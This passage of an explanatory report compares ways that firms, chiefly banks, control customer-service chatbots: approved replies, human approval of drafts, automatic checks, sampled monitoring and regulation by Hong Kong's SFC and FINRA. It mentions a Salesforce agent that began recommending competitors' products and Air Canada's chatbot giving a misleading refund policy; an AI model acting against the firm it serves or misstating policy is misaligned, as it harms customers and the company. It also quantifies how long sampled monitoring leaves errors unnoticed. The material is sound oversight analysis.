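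A vaccine chatbot in Colorado shows how much a team can improve such a system after launch. The text-message chatbot had prepared answers in English and Spanish, and 2,479 people asked it 3,994 questions over 11 months. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 91.1% and averaged 74.8%, according to AJMC's *Chatbot Systems Using AI May Feasibly Provide Access to Information* (2023), a report on the developers' own study. The team began with only 51 topics, so some of the early errors were probably due to missing answers. It added topics as questions came in and had released 55 versions by the end. A company that never updated the first version would have misled or disappointed nearly half of its customers.

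Both chatbots predate the current language models, which need no training examples for each topic. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now rather old model, to sort 5,500 messages into 150 topics; 1,000 of the messages fitted none of them. Claude sorted 88.5% correctly, against 89.1% for a classifier trained on thousands of examples, which is a statistical tie. The classifier did better on messages that fitted a topic (96.0% against 89.2%), but Claude was better at recognising those that fitted none (85.6% against 58.1%).

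Language models can also use a new list immediately. Rodrigues and Vas trained a classifier on 75 topics and then tested it on 75 others. It scored zero because it could only give answers from the old list, while Claude scored about 94% on both lists. When a bank launches a product, a language model can therefore start using the new replies as soon as staff have approved them.

Some language models are not good enough at choosing among approved replies. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports tests of 41 small models that companies can run on their own computers. None scored above 80% on a set of 77 banking intents. Casanueva and colleagues' trained classifier had scored about 94% on the same intents in 2020. On questions from users of a fantasy cricket game, the best model scored 53.7%. A bank with a stable list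 of topics and plenty of labelled questions may therefore do better with a trained classifier.

The most recent results come from Dialpad, which makes call-centre software. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared 22 models, none of them trained for the task. Nine were decision models, which return one of the allowed options with a probability instead of writing text. In one test, which closely resembles the last step of Parlant's method, each model read a conversation and three help articles, and had to pick the article that answered the customer's question or say that none did. The best model was right 79.0% of the time.

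In another test, the models sorted invented customer messages into between 4 and 21 intents. The best overall score was 86.1%. The table shows results for five of the models, with separate scores for the 618 messages that fitted an intent and the 144 that fitted none.

| Model | Type | Correct when an intent fitted | Correct when none fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Language model | 86.4% | 84.7% |
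| Qwen-3.8-27B | Language model | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| OpenJev | Decision model | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV | Decision model | 92.1% | 21.5% |

OpenJev and JEV were the most accurate of the 22 models when the right answer was on the list, but when it wasn't, they usually picked an answer anyway. In a strict chatbot, a model like that would rarely send the no-match message. A bank would miss this problem if it tested only questions with known answers, so its test files should also include plenty that the approved set can't answer.

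The probabilities can help identify which choices are reliable. When JEV gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% overall. Laskar and colleagues count 14 errors among these choices, which implies that roughly 480 of the 762 messages met the threshold. A bank could send replies automatically in those cases and use a menu, a stronger model or a handoff for the rest. But 12 of the 14 errors were on messages that fitted no intent, so a high threshold doesn't fully prevent JEV from choosing an intent when none fits.

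None of these tests included the strongest language models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Most also used single messages, whereas a model in a real chatbot can use the whole conversation or ask the customer what they mean. The figures are a reason to measure how well a chatbot chooses replies, but not a reliable estimate of how often a good one would choose wrongly today.

### Fixing the steps and leaving the words free

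Some companies control what the chatbot does instead of what it writes. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, offers Agent Graph to map out the stages of a task and Agent Script to add fixed instructions about what must happen at each stage. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* gives the example of a service agent that must check a customer's membership status and order history before doing anything else, but is free to interpret the request and word its answer.

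For the refund question, a script could require the chatbot to verify the customer's identity and look up the refund before the model writes a reply. Scripts suit long procedures such as closing a credit card, where the chatbot has to check for disputes and unpaid balances in the right order. A set of approved replies can't enforce that order by itself, because the chatbot could close a card when it shouldn't and still send an approved reply such as "We've closed your card."

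Salesforce says it turned to scripts after problems with its own agents. One, which quizzed sales staff about new products, sometimes focused too much on obscure technical details from a 50-page document. Another, which served customers, began recommending competitors' software. When the company told it never to mention another company's product, it could no longer help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company finally fixed this by instructing the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it represented Salesforce.

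This example is weak support for scripts, since the rigid rule failed and the solution was a loose instruction that the model had to interpret. It shows why a company might not want to decide everything in advance. An approved set of replies written under the original ban would have had the same gap, and customers asking about other software would have got the no-match message until somebody wrote the missing replies. Salesforce also reports that adjusting agents already in use is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but it gives no data to support the figure or to show how often scripted agents make mistakes.

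A bank can combine the two kinds of control by scripting the refund lookup and using an approved template to report the result. If it scripts only the lookup, the chatbot will look up the right refund, but the model can still get the amount or date wrong when it writes the reply.

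## The case for having an employee approve each reply before it is sent

Live human approval lets an employee read every draft and correct a wrong amount or date before the customer sees it. The company doesn't have to predict what customers will ask, and a person still reads every sentence before it is sent.

Suppose a customer writes to the example bank, "I swapped my gold card for the basic one last month, and last week you took the gold fee anyway. Can I get it back?" The model finds the fee policy, looks up the account and drafts, "Yes, you're within the 30 days and you've held your card for over two years." The employee sees the conversation, the draft and, if the bank has designed the screen well, the policy and account record the model used. The record shows the customer has had the basic card for only a month. The employee isn't sure whether the years with the gold card count, so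 they ask a colleague before correcting the draft. They would have sent a correct draft unchanged and replaced a hopeless one with their own reply.

If the bank sends a reply under the name "Maria in card services", the customer will reasonably assume that Maria has read it and agrees with it. She therefore needs enough time to read each reply and the authority to change it.

### Why keep a person in every conversation?

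The main advantage over an approved reply set is that an employee can answer a question that nobody at the bank foresaw, such as the one about swapped cards. A chatbot limited to approved replies would probably have sent the standard message about fees, which doesn't mention swaps, or said that it couldn't help.

An employee can also make exceptions. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 33 because they spent the past month in hospital. The policy doesn't allow it, but a sensible employee might refund the fee anyway or ask a supervisor. The bank could add hospital stays to the policy, but other customers will have good reasons it didn't list, such as a house fire. If the bank let the model make exceptions, people would soon learn which stories get refunds. Employees can be fooled too, but the bank can limit how much each of them may refund and ask them afterwards why they did it.

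Live approval also produces a record of the model's mistakes, because each edit gives the bank a draft and a better version of it. If employees change "60 days" to "30 days" 200 times in a week, the model is probably working from an outdated page, and the bank can find and remove it. But employees also edit drafts because they dislike the tone, so the bank should have them mark whether they corrected a fact, added something or just changed the style. Accepted drafts are weaker evidence that the model was right, since reviewers miss errors.

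Finally, employee approval lets a company use a model long before it would trust the model to write to customers alone. The drawback is that reading 400,000 drafts a month takes a lot of staff. The case is therefore strongest for conversations that employees would have handled anyway, where the draft saves them work, and for replies where a mistake would be expensive.

### EricaAssist advises employees during calls

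Bank of America's EricaAssist keeps an employee in the conversation, but it isn't live approval in this sense. During a phone call, it summarises for the employee why the customer is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps, which depend on the employee's role and the customer's relationship with the bank. In July 2026, Bank of America said that more than 18,000 customer service representatives used the tool, that its new generative features delivered guidance in under three seconds, and that it shortened the average call by nearly a minute.

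The bank didn't say how long the average call was or how it had measured the saving. It announced the figure on the same day as the generative features, so some or all of the saving may have come from the older version.

EricaAssist doesn't draft every message to a customer. The employee listens, reads the guidance and decides what to say. They have to understand the advice well enough to explain it, so they have a better chance of noticing bad advice than if they only had to click "send". But an employee who trusts a wrong deadline on the screen will repeat it in their own words.

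### Do suggested replies make employees better?

The best-known evidence comes from an older tool that did suggest wording. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats of about 40 minutes. The tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with further training on the company's conversations that gave extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

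The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. Agents in the same team therefore got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting access with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers decided who went first, so this wasn't a randomised trial. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results. However, the researchers had no data on the other half, so they compared the agents who got the tool with all the agents who didn't have access.

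With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. They finished each chat almost four minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

The weakest fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the best fifth solved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning, because when the software broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they first got access. Data from these breakdowns are limited, but they are some evidence against the worry that people who work from drafts forget how to do the job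 themselves.

The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by about 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. It made no suggestions on topics with too little training data, so employees had to write those replies themselves. This supports the claim that live approval can handle unexpected questions, but the employee has to know enough to answer without a draft.

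On average, agents followed only 38% of the suggestions. If the company had sent every suggestion to the customer without review, most of the messages would have been ones an agent chose not to send. Agents may have passed over a suggestion because they had a better reply in mind or had already started typing, so the low rate doesn't mean that most suggestions were wrong.

A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba used random assignment on a much larger scale. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. Customers started with a chatbot that offered solutions from a fixed list, and could go on to an agent if it didn't help. About half the agents had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution at the start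 of each chat. These agents could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

Agents used the drafts in 21.5% of chats and sent the text unchanged in about four out of five of those. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat, which took almost eight minutes, by about six seconds and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These averages include the chats in which agents ignored the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it raised ratings by about 0.18 points.

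But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, and 38% did. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new powers, such as permission to offer a bigger refund. The example bank would have the same problem if it hired people to approve drafts but didn't let them make exceptions.

Access to the assistant lowered the ratings of the top fifth of agents by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. These agents used the drafts less than anyone else, so blind trust is unlikely to explain the decline. They were handling several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly later on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small fall in quality among the best agents, and suggest that the drafts may distract them or lead them to accept merely adequate replies.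 A bank could let its best employees turn the drafts off, but it would then lose their corrections, which are probably the most useful.

Both studies compare employees who had AI suggestions with employees who didn't. Neither includes customers who received the model's drafts directly, so neither measures how many mistakes the employees prevented. The Alibaba agents used drafts with a mismatched diagnosis almost as often as other drafts, which suggests that some mistakes reached customers. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better drafts would leave employees less to correct, but employees might also stop reading them carefully.

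### Hong Kong's rule for investment advice

Some regulators expect a person to check what a model writes. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which supervises brokers and fund managers, issued a circular on generative AI on 12 November 2024, effective immediately. Firms were already using language models to answer clients through public chatbots.

The duty to check applies to what the SFC calls high-risk uses, which generally include giving clients investment recommendations, advice or research. For these uses, according to the text of the circular reposted by ComplianceDirect, firms should have a person review the model's output "for factual accuracy before relaying it to the user".

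If the example bank's brokerage arm operated in Hong Kong, an employee would have to check "With your savings, you'd be better off in our index fund" before the customer saw it, but probably wouldn't have to check "Your trade settled on 3 December". In the US, FINRA's rule may not require prior approval for the index fund recommendation, because only one customer receives it. Hong Kong's SFC bases its requirement on the message's purpose, which makes more sense for a chatbot that words each recommendation differently.

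Firms may, however, apply the SFC's circular in proportion to the risk, and Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that the SFC may be flexible about human review, depending on the use. The reviewer's task is also narrow. The SFC worries that a faulty model could lead firms to recommend unsuitable products, but a message can describe a fund accurately and still recommend it to somebody who needs the money next month. A reviewer who checks only the facts would let that message through. The SFC has separate rules on suitability, so a sensible firm would have the same person check both the facts and suitability.

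Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) lists the measures the SFC requires for high-risk uses besides human review. Firms must test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and keep testing and monitoring the model even when a person reviews its output. If clients deal with the model directly, the firm must tell them each time that they are using AI and that it may be wrong.

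The circular still applied in July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in a commentary on newer SFC cybersecurity guidance, referred firms back to the circular and to their duty to notify the SFC about high-risk uses.

Hong Kong's banks have a different regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which also wants a "human in the loop" when they use generative AI with customers. The law firm Timothy Loh says this applies during early deployment. Mondaq's *HKMA enhanced consumer protection in the use of GenAI by authorized institutions* mentions the early stage only in connection with validating the model, and says the human's role is to keep control of the decision-making process. A bank could arguably do that without having somebody read every message. If Timothy Loh's reading is right, the regulator sees human checking partly as a way to introduce a new system safely, and banks may be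 able to relax it later.

### How Utah loosens review in stages

A medical pilot in Utah has a fixed schedule for relaxing human checks. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) described the schedule in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

| Patients | What a physician does |
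|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The first stage is live approval, and the later ones are forms of monitored deployment. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a bad choice could do once physicians stop approving each one.

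The second stage matters because 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a certain dangerous error with one patient in 500. The chance that it doesn't happen at all among the first 100 is

(1 − 1/500)^100 ≈ 0.82

so the physicians would probably see nothing wrong before they stopped approving prescriptions in advance. The chance that it doesn't happen among the first 500 is about 37%. Reviewing all of those decisions makes it much more likely that a physician will find the problem, though possibly after a patient has started the wrong treatment.

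A bank could use the same schedule for its chatbot, but with different numbers. At nine replies a minute, the example bank would reach its 500th reply in less than an hour, before it had seen many kinds of question. It would do better to count replies separately for each topic, so that employees might check only a sample of replies about lost cards while still approving every reply about disputed payments. Each step should depend on how many serious corrections employees have had to make, as well as on the number of replies. If the bank switches to a new model, it should go back to having employees approve every reply for a while, because its record of corrections comes from the old model.

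## The case for open-ended replies with testing, automatic checks and monitoring

Once employees stop reading every draft, a bank needs another way to keep a language model's replies accurate. Supporters of open-ended replies would have the bank approve the system and its limits instead of each reply. The bank decides which topics the chatbot may discuss, which documents it may use and what it may promise. The bank then tests whether the chatbot keeps to those limits and has employees concentrate on the conversations where a mistake would do the most harm.

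Open-ended replies help customers most when a question has several parts. Suppose somebody writes to the example bank, "You took the $95 fee on Tuesday and I'm moving to Lisbon in January. Do I get it back if I close the card? I've got a hotel booked on it." The approved replies may include good answers about refunds, closing a card and pending payments, but probably none that explains how the three affect one another. A language model could write, "We can refund the $95, and you don't have to close the card to get it. If the hotel hasn't charged you yet, keep the card open until it has."

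Supporters also doubt that people can usefully check machine-written messages one at a time. In a letter to FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, the data scientist Gupta (2026) writes that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them is "theater" (*Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*). Gupta would have firms supervise the model instead, as banks already do with other models that have serious consequences. Under US guidance known as SR 26-2, people independent of the business that owns a model test it before launch and challenge its results, and the bank documents the model's limitations and keeps monitoring it.

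The comparison works for the procedure but less well for the evidence. A bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default eventually finds out who defaulted. It may never find out that a customer believed a wrong refund deadline given by its chatbot, so it has to look for such mistakes.

### Checks before the customer sees the reply

The question about Lisbon first goes through a topic check, where a small model classifies the subject as allowed or not. The example bank might allow cards, fees and payments but not investments. The check would stop "Should I put my savings in your index fund?" It could easily miss "Is this card worth $95 a year, or should I invest the money?", because most of that message is about a card fee. A strict check also blocks some ordinary questions.

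The same stage can check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into an inappropriate or harmful reply. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about UK public services from official guidance. Its guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That is about one attempt for every 52 questions. This is a good result, but the count can't include attempts that nobody recognised.

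Next, the software retrieves the bank's pages on fees, closing a card and pending payments. This makes the model less likely to answer from its general knowledge of credit cards, which may describe another bank's policy. Retrieval can still miss the right page or find an outdated one. Earlier messages in the chat can also cause errors. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guidance, recommends clearing the chat before asking about something new to get more accurate answers.

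If the search finds nothing useful, the chatbot can decline to answer or ask what the customer means. The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, added clarifying questions after its first pilot because some people had asked ambiguous questions and received no answer.

Once the model has drafted a reply, another model can split the draft into separate claims and look for a passage that supports each one. This check should catch a draft that gives customers 60 days to ask for a refund when the policy allows 30. It won't catch a draft that accurately summarizes an outdated page.

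Omissions are harder to catch. The policy supports every claim in "You can get the fee back if you ask within 30 days", but the reply leaves out the two-year condition. The bank could add a check that lists the policy's conditions and tests whether the draft mentions each one or the account record already shows whether the customer meets it. This makes replies longer, and the model that checks a draft may misread the policy in the same way as the model that wrote it.

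The next check looks for commitments, such as a refund that no account lookup has confirmed. A list of forbidden phrases would miss "You should see the $95 back on your card by Friday", which promises a refund without using the word. It is safer to let only the refund system produce that sentence, using an approved template, after it has made the payment. The model can still write the rest of the reply.

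If a check blocks the draft, the model can try again, and after a second failure the bank can hand the conversation to an employee. The bank can also do this whenever a customer asks, or when the conversation is about a death or a disputed payment. But a handoff won't help a customer who believes a wrong answer.

These checks take time, especially when they need the complete draft. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The Government Digital Service is considering streaming, which shows users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but it would mean redesigning some guardrails, because they can't block text that users have already read.

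### What the company can do afterwards

The bank logs each conversation, along with the passages the model retrieved, the draft, the result of every check and the model's version. The log doesn't prevent mistakes, but the later controls depend on it. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, advises brokers to monitor the prompts that go into a model as well as its output. A reviewer who sees only the output might find an answer sensible without knowing that the customer had asked about a different card.

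Employees then read a sample of the conversations and can catch mistakes that every automatic check missed, such as a reply that is true but useless. They will miss most individual errors because they read only a small share of the replies, and they may not recognise a wrong deadline unless they can see the policy beside the reply.

When a reviewer finds an error, the bank has to correct its cause as well as the reply. If the cause was an outdated page, the bank can use the log to list every reply based on that page, use a model to pick out those that gave the wrong deadline, and write to the customers who received them. This is slower than searching for one fixed sentence, but it largely answers the objection that varied wording makes mistakes impossible to trace. It works less well when the page was right and the model misstated it, because most replies based on that page will be correct.

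The bank should add the customer's question to its test file and rerun all the tests before releasing the fix, because a new instruction can cause problems in other replies. Salesforce found this when it banned its agent from mentioning competitors.

If the errors are serious, the bank can switch off one topic or the whole chatbot. Singapore's health ministry switched off Ask Jamie only after screenshots of its advice had spread online. The bank would do better to decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, justify a shutdown, and to authorise an employee on duty to order one. It also needs a fallback, such as menus with approved replies, because its call centre couldn't suddenly take on 100,000 conversations a month.

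### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

Suppose reviewers read *n* replies a day, a fraction *p* of replies contain a certain error, and reviewers recognise a fraction *r* of the errors they read. They will find *npr* errors a day on average, so the expected wait for the first one is about

1 / (*npr*) days

At the example bank, employees read 4,000 of the 400,000 replies a month, or about 133 a day. If they recognise 80% of errors and 1% of replies are wrong in some way, they will find the first error in about a day:

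1 / (133 × 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.9 days

A particular error is usually much rarer. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong answer to customers who recently swapped one card for another, and this affects one reply in 10,000:

1 / (133 × 0.0001 × 0.8) ≈ 94 days

That is only an average, and there is a 37% chance that the error will still be undiscovered after 94 days. The bank would have to wait about 280 days for a 95% chance of finding it. The formula also treats the replies as independent, but the bank reads whole conversations, so a second instance of the same error in one conversation adds little to the chance of detection.

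Employees read one reply in 100 and recognise four errors in five, so they catch about one wrong reply in 125. On average, about 125 customers would therefore get the wrong answer before anyone discovers the error. That number is the same for rare and common errors, although rare ones take longer to find.

The bank can find the card-swap error sooner if employees read more of the replies on risky topics, provided it guesses correctly which topics those are. Suppose the error occurs only in replies about fees, which are 5% of the total, so the error rate among those replies is one in 500. If employees spend half their reading time on fees, the expected wait falls from 94 days to about nine. They then read fewer replies on other topics, which is sensible if a mistake about branch opening hours, for example, does customers little harm.

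Recognising errors more reliably helps just as much as reading more replies. Reviewers who see the reply without the policy and the account record might recognise 20% of missing conditions instead of 80%. The average wait would then be more than a year, and about 500 customers would get the wrong answer.

A model could instead check all 13,333 replies each day and pass suspicious ones to employees. Even if it flagged only 30% of the card-swap errors and employees recognised 80% of those, the wait would be about three days. But if it also flagged 1% of correct replies, the false alarms would take up all the employees' reading time. The model may also be unable to detect certain errors, so a bank still needs people to read some replies that no model flagged.

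Customers' complaints may reveal an error sooner than any of this, especially if the bank links each complaint to the conversation that caused it.

### Why release a chatbot gradually?

Suppose the example bank first gives the chatbot to 5% of its customers. The chatbot sends about 667 replies a day, and employees still read 133 of them. The expected wait for the card-swap error is still 94 days, because *n*, *p* and *r* haven't changed. But employees now read one reply in five, so only about six customers get the wrong answer before someone notices.

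A gradual release loses much of this benefit if the bank expands too quickly. If it started with 5% of customers and doubled that share every two weeks, it would reach all of them in ten weeks, sooner than the average wait. A small release may also include no customers with unusual problems, particularly if its participants are volunteers who like new technology.

The Government Digital Service released GOV.UK Chat in stages. In the first public pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, or about one in 22. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of them, or about half.

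A soft launch in the app followed in March 2026, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch on 14 May. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, who could opt in to the chatbot. The tax publisher Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* reported that the chatbot had had more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions since the soft launch. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot an experimental tool.

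### How well GOV.UK Chat answers

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% by March 2026. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, a kind of mistake that a check for unsupported claims tends to miss. The team also scores how strictly replies follow the pages the chatbot retrieves, one of six criteria in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

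GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, out of 100 such questions it would answer about 79 accurately and nine inaccurately or incompletely, and leave 12 unanswered. VIRA, the vaccine chatbot with approved replies, had similar proportions of each in its developers' tests. But VIRA covered only one subject, while GOV.UK Chat answers questions on subjects ranging from tax to visas. The two teams also judged accuracy differently, so the comparison mainly shows how many more subjects a chatbot can cover without a fixed list of replies.

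An accuracy of 90% would be unacceptable to Bank of America's executives, who rejected an error rate of 2%. But for the UK government, giving no answer may be worse, because someone who gets none from GOV.UK Chat may ask another chatbot. The Government Digital Service cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools and that three-quarters of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes. It says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants do, but it doesn't give their scores.

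This is the best argument for accepting some errors from a public information service. It is weaker for a bank, because no consumer chatbot can look up a customer's account, and customers are more likely to hold the bank to an answer it gave them.

In a follow-up survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. However, these percentages apparently come from only 45 responses, so either could easily be off by more than ten points. Users can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Some wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, but in March 2026 the chatbot could not transfer them to one. That matters because the service is meant to relieve busy helplines. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, guidance from the UK's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, gives the government's figure of more than 100,000 calls a day to those helplines.

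The Government Digital Service built the system so it can switch to newer models as they appear. Its accuracy has improved partly because the models have improved, but the 90% figure applies only to the system the team tested.

Itaú and Commerzbank have also offered customers open-ended chatbots. This shows that some banks accept the risk, but not how often the replies are right.

### FINRA's July 2026 proposal

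FINRA may soon give US brokers more freedom to supervise chatbots in this way. On 9 July 2026 it proposed to let each firm decide which kinds of retail communication a principal (a qualified supervisor) must approve in advance.

The current approval requirement is hard to apply to AI because it depends on how many people will receive a message and on whether the message recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products. A firm can determine both before it publishes an advert, but nobody knows whether a chatbot's reply will recommend anything until the model has written it. FINRA adds that the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the problem worse. It has a similar difficulty with social media, where its rules treat fixed posts and live discussion differently although many posts are now both.

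Under the proposal, each firm would need written procedures, suited to its size and business, that are "reasonably designed" to make its retail communications comply with FINRA's standards. The firm would consider eight factors and could add others. The table's examples are hypothetical messages and decisions at the example bank's brokerage arm.

| Factor | What it might mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|
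| How complex the product is, and how familiar the firm is with it | A person approves replies about options trading but not about opening an account |
| The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message | The firm considers the people who test and supervise the model |
| Whether the message recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products | "You'd be better off in our index fund" |
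| Whether it promotes an affiliate's or another company's product | "Our partner's annuity pays more" |
| Whether it seems tailored to a particular audience or person | "With your savings, I'd choose this fund" |
| Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons | "This fund beat its rivals last year" |
| The medium and how the firm distributes the message | A chat window on the public website gets closer review than one for existing clients |
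| Past problems with particular products, services or methods | Reviewers have already found wrong replies about margin loans |

The factors fit chatbots better than a count of recipients does. A personal recommendation to buy the index fund would attract attention for at least two reasons, even if only one customer received that wording. But FINRA doesn't say how much weight each factor should have, or even whether a tailored message is riskier than a general one. None of the factors covers how well an AI tool did in tests, although elsewhere in the notice FINRA says firms should vet, test and monitor such tools.

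If a firm doesn't review every retail communication before use, its procedures should include staff training, a record of that training, and surveillance and follow-up to make sure that people follow the procedures. The firm would have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request. Training makes sense when employees write the messages, but it does little to change what a language model writes. A firm using a chatbot would therefore depend almost entirely on surveillance, for which FINRA proposes no minimum sample or detection rate.

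Messages would still have to be fair and balanced, and could not make false or misleading claims. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. A qualified principal would still review communications under the firm's procedures, and a cautious firm could keep approving every one in advance. For one year, new firms would still have to file widely distributed messages with FINRA before using them, though the year would start with their first filing instead of the date they joined.

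The proposal would also loosen two narrower rules. Firms could publish certain fund rankings and comparisons before filing them with FINRA, and general standards of fairness would replace some detailed disclosure requirements for recommendations. FINRA concedes that investors may act on a misleading fund comparison before anyone corrects it. It also acknowledges that firms may check some messages less, but expects no material loss of protection because firms can concentrate on riskier ones. This expectation is reasonable only if firms can tell which messages are risky.

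### What the letters to FINRA asked for

Several people who wrote to FINRA before comments closed on 11 September supported the change. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, written by a senior advertising supervision principal, argued that firms should put their reviewers where they do the most good. The International Council for Derivative Trading pointed out that the existing rule dates from a time when firms produced a countable number of separate pieces. It wanted FINRA to assess the qualifications of the person who reviews an AI-generated message, since no person wrote it.

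Other supporters worried about how the proposal would work. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, asked whether a firm must review every message to decide how risky it is, or may rely on a documented sample. This is a serious problem for a risk-based rule, because a firm saves no work if an employee must read every message to decide which ones need an employee's review. Collins also asked how FINRA would decide whether a sample was good enough. The detection formula could help answer this, because a firm could state how long it expects a given error to go unnoticed, and FINRA could object if that was too long.

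In practice, a firm with a busy chatbot would use another model to sort the messages. Jaime Arroyave, who used to run compliance technology at a brokerage firm, argued in *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that this reviewing model needs its own controls, and that the firm should record which version judged each message and track both its false alarms and the problems it misses. Arroyave also complained that FINRA never defines "reasonably designed", so a firm acting in good faith might learn what FINRA meant only during an enforcement case.

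Arroyave wanted people to review ambiguous or slang-heavy messages by default, because language models misread phrases such as "I got murdered on that position". A strong model of late 2026 would probably understand that phrase. But deciding whether a friendly "you can't go wrong with this one" amounts to a guarantee takes judgement, and a firm has good reason to leave that decision to a person.

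Gupta's letter contains the most detailed alternative. Before launch, a firm would test its model for failures that Rule 2210 forbids, such as misleading claims about performance and missing risk warnings. It would then monitor live messages for the same failures and call in a person when set thresholds were reached. Messages involving performance claims or complex products would go to employees, who would also check a sample of the rest. Gupta worries that without such requirements, firms could relabel what they already do as "risk-based".

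Most of these writers work in finance or compliance, and their support doesn't show that investors would be as well protected. State securities regulators were more cautious when FINRA asked about modernising its rules in 2025. Their association, NASAA (2025), said any changes should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. FINRA's request was much broader than its proposal to relax prior approval, which came a year later.

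In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, approved a different change to Rule 2210. According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), brokers will be able to show some investors projected returns if they explain the assumptions and risks and keep records of the source. FINRA said these projections should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to the public. A brokerage chatbot open to the public should therefore still block a reply such as "This fund should return 7% a year".

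The SEC's decision didn't change who must approve a message. To relax that requirement, FINRA would have to file a final version of its July proposal and get the SEC's approval. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have filed one.

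## Whether prior approval changes who is legally responsible

FINRA's July proposal would let brokers stop approving some messages in advance, but they would remain responsible for every message they send. Companies in other industries also face the question of whether prior approval changes their legal responsibility. The few rulings on chatbots so far mostly support the view that a company must answer for a false statement whoever approved it, and that approval therefore helps only by making false statements rarer. The opposing view is that pre-approval protects a company legally, because it can show that a qualified person checked the statement. Evidence of careful checking can still matter in some kinds of case.

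### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The airline's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, then a return ticket a few days later, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. But the airline's policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, ruled out applications after travel. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

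Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that

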